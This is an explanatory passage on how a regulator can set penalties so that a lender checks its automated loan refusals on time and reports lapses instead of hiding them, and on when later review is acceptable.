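Checking on time costs the lender least, and after a lapse, reporting costs less than hiding it. If the lender paid nothing for a lapse that it reported, it could skip the check whenever staff were busy and catch up later at no extra cost. If it paid $1 million for a reported lapse, hiding the lapse would cost less. A regulator won't know the real chance that a hidden lapse will be discovered, so it can't set the amounts this precisely, but it can keep some penalty for every serious lapse and a much larger one for concealment.

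The penalty should fall on the organisation, not on the employee who noticed the problem. An employee who expects to be blamed for a missing queue of refusals has good reason not to mention it. The EDPS checklist recommends that failures lead to a review of the whole system instead of a search for a scapegoat.

An organisation may also decide that checking every output in advance is not worth the resources. Proportionate rules allow this, and for low-risk outputs a scheduled review afterwards may be the better use of staff. The lender would have to choose later review before it sends the refusals, assess the risk to applicants, and stop telling them that a person reads every refusal first.
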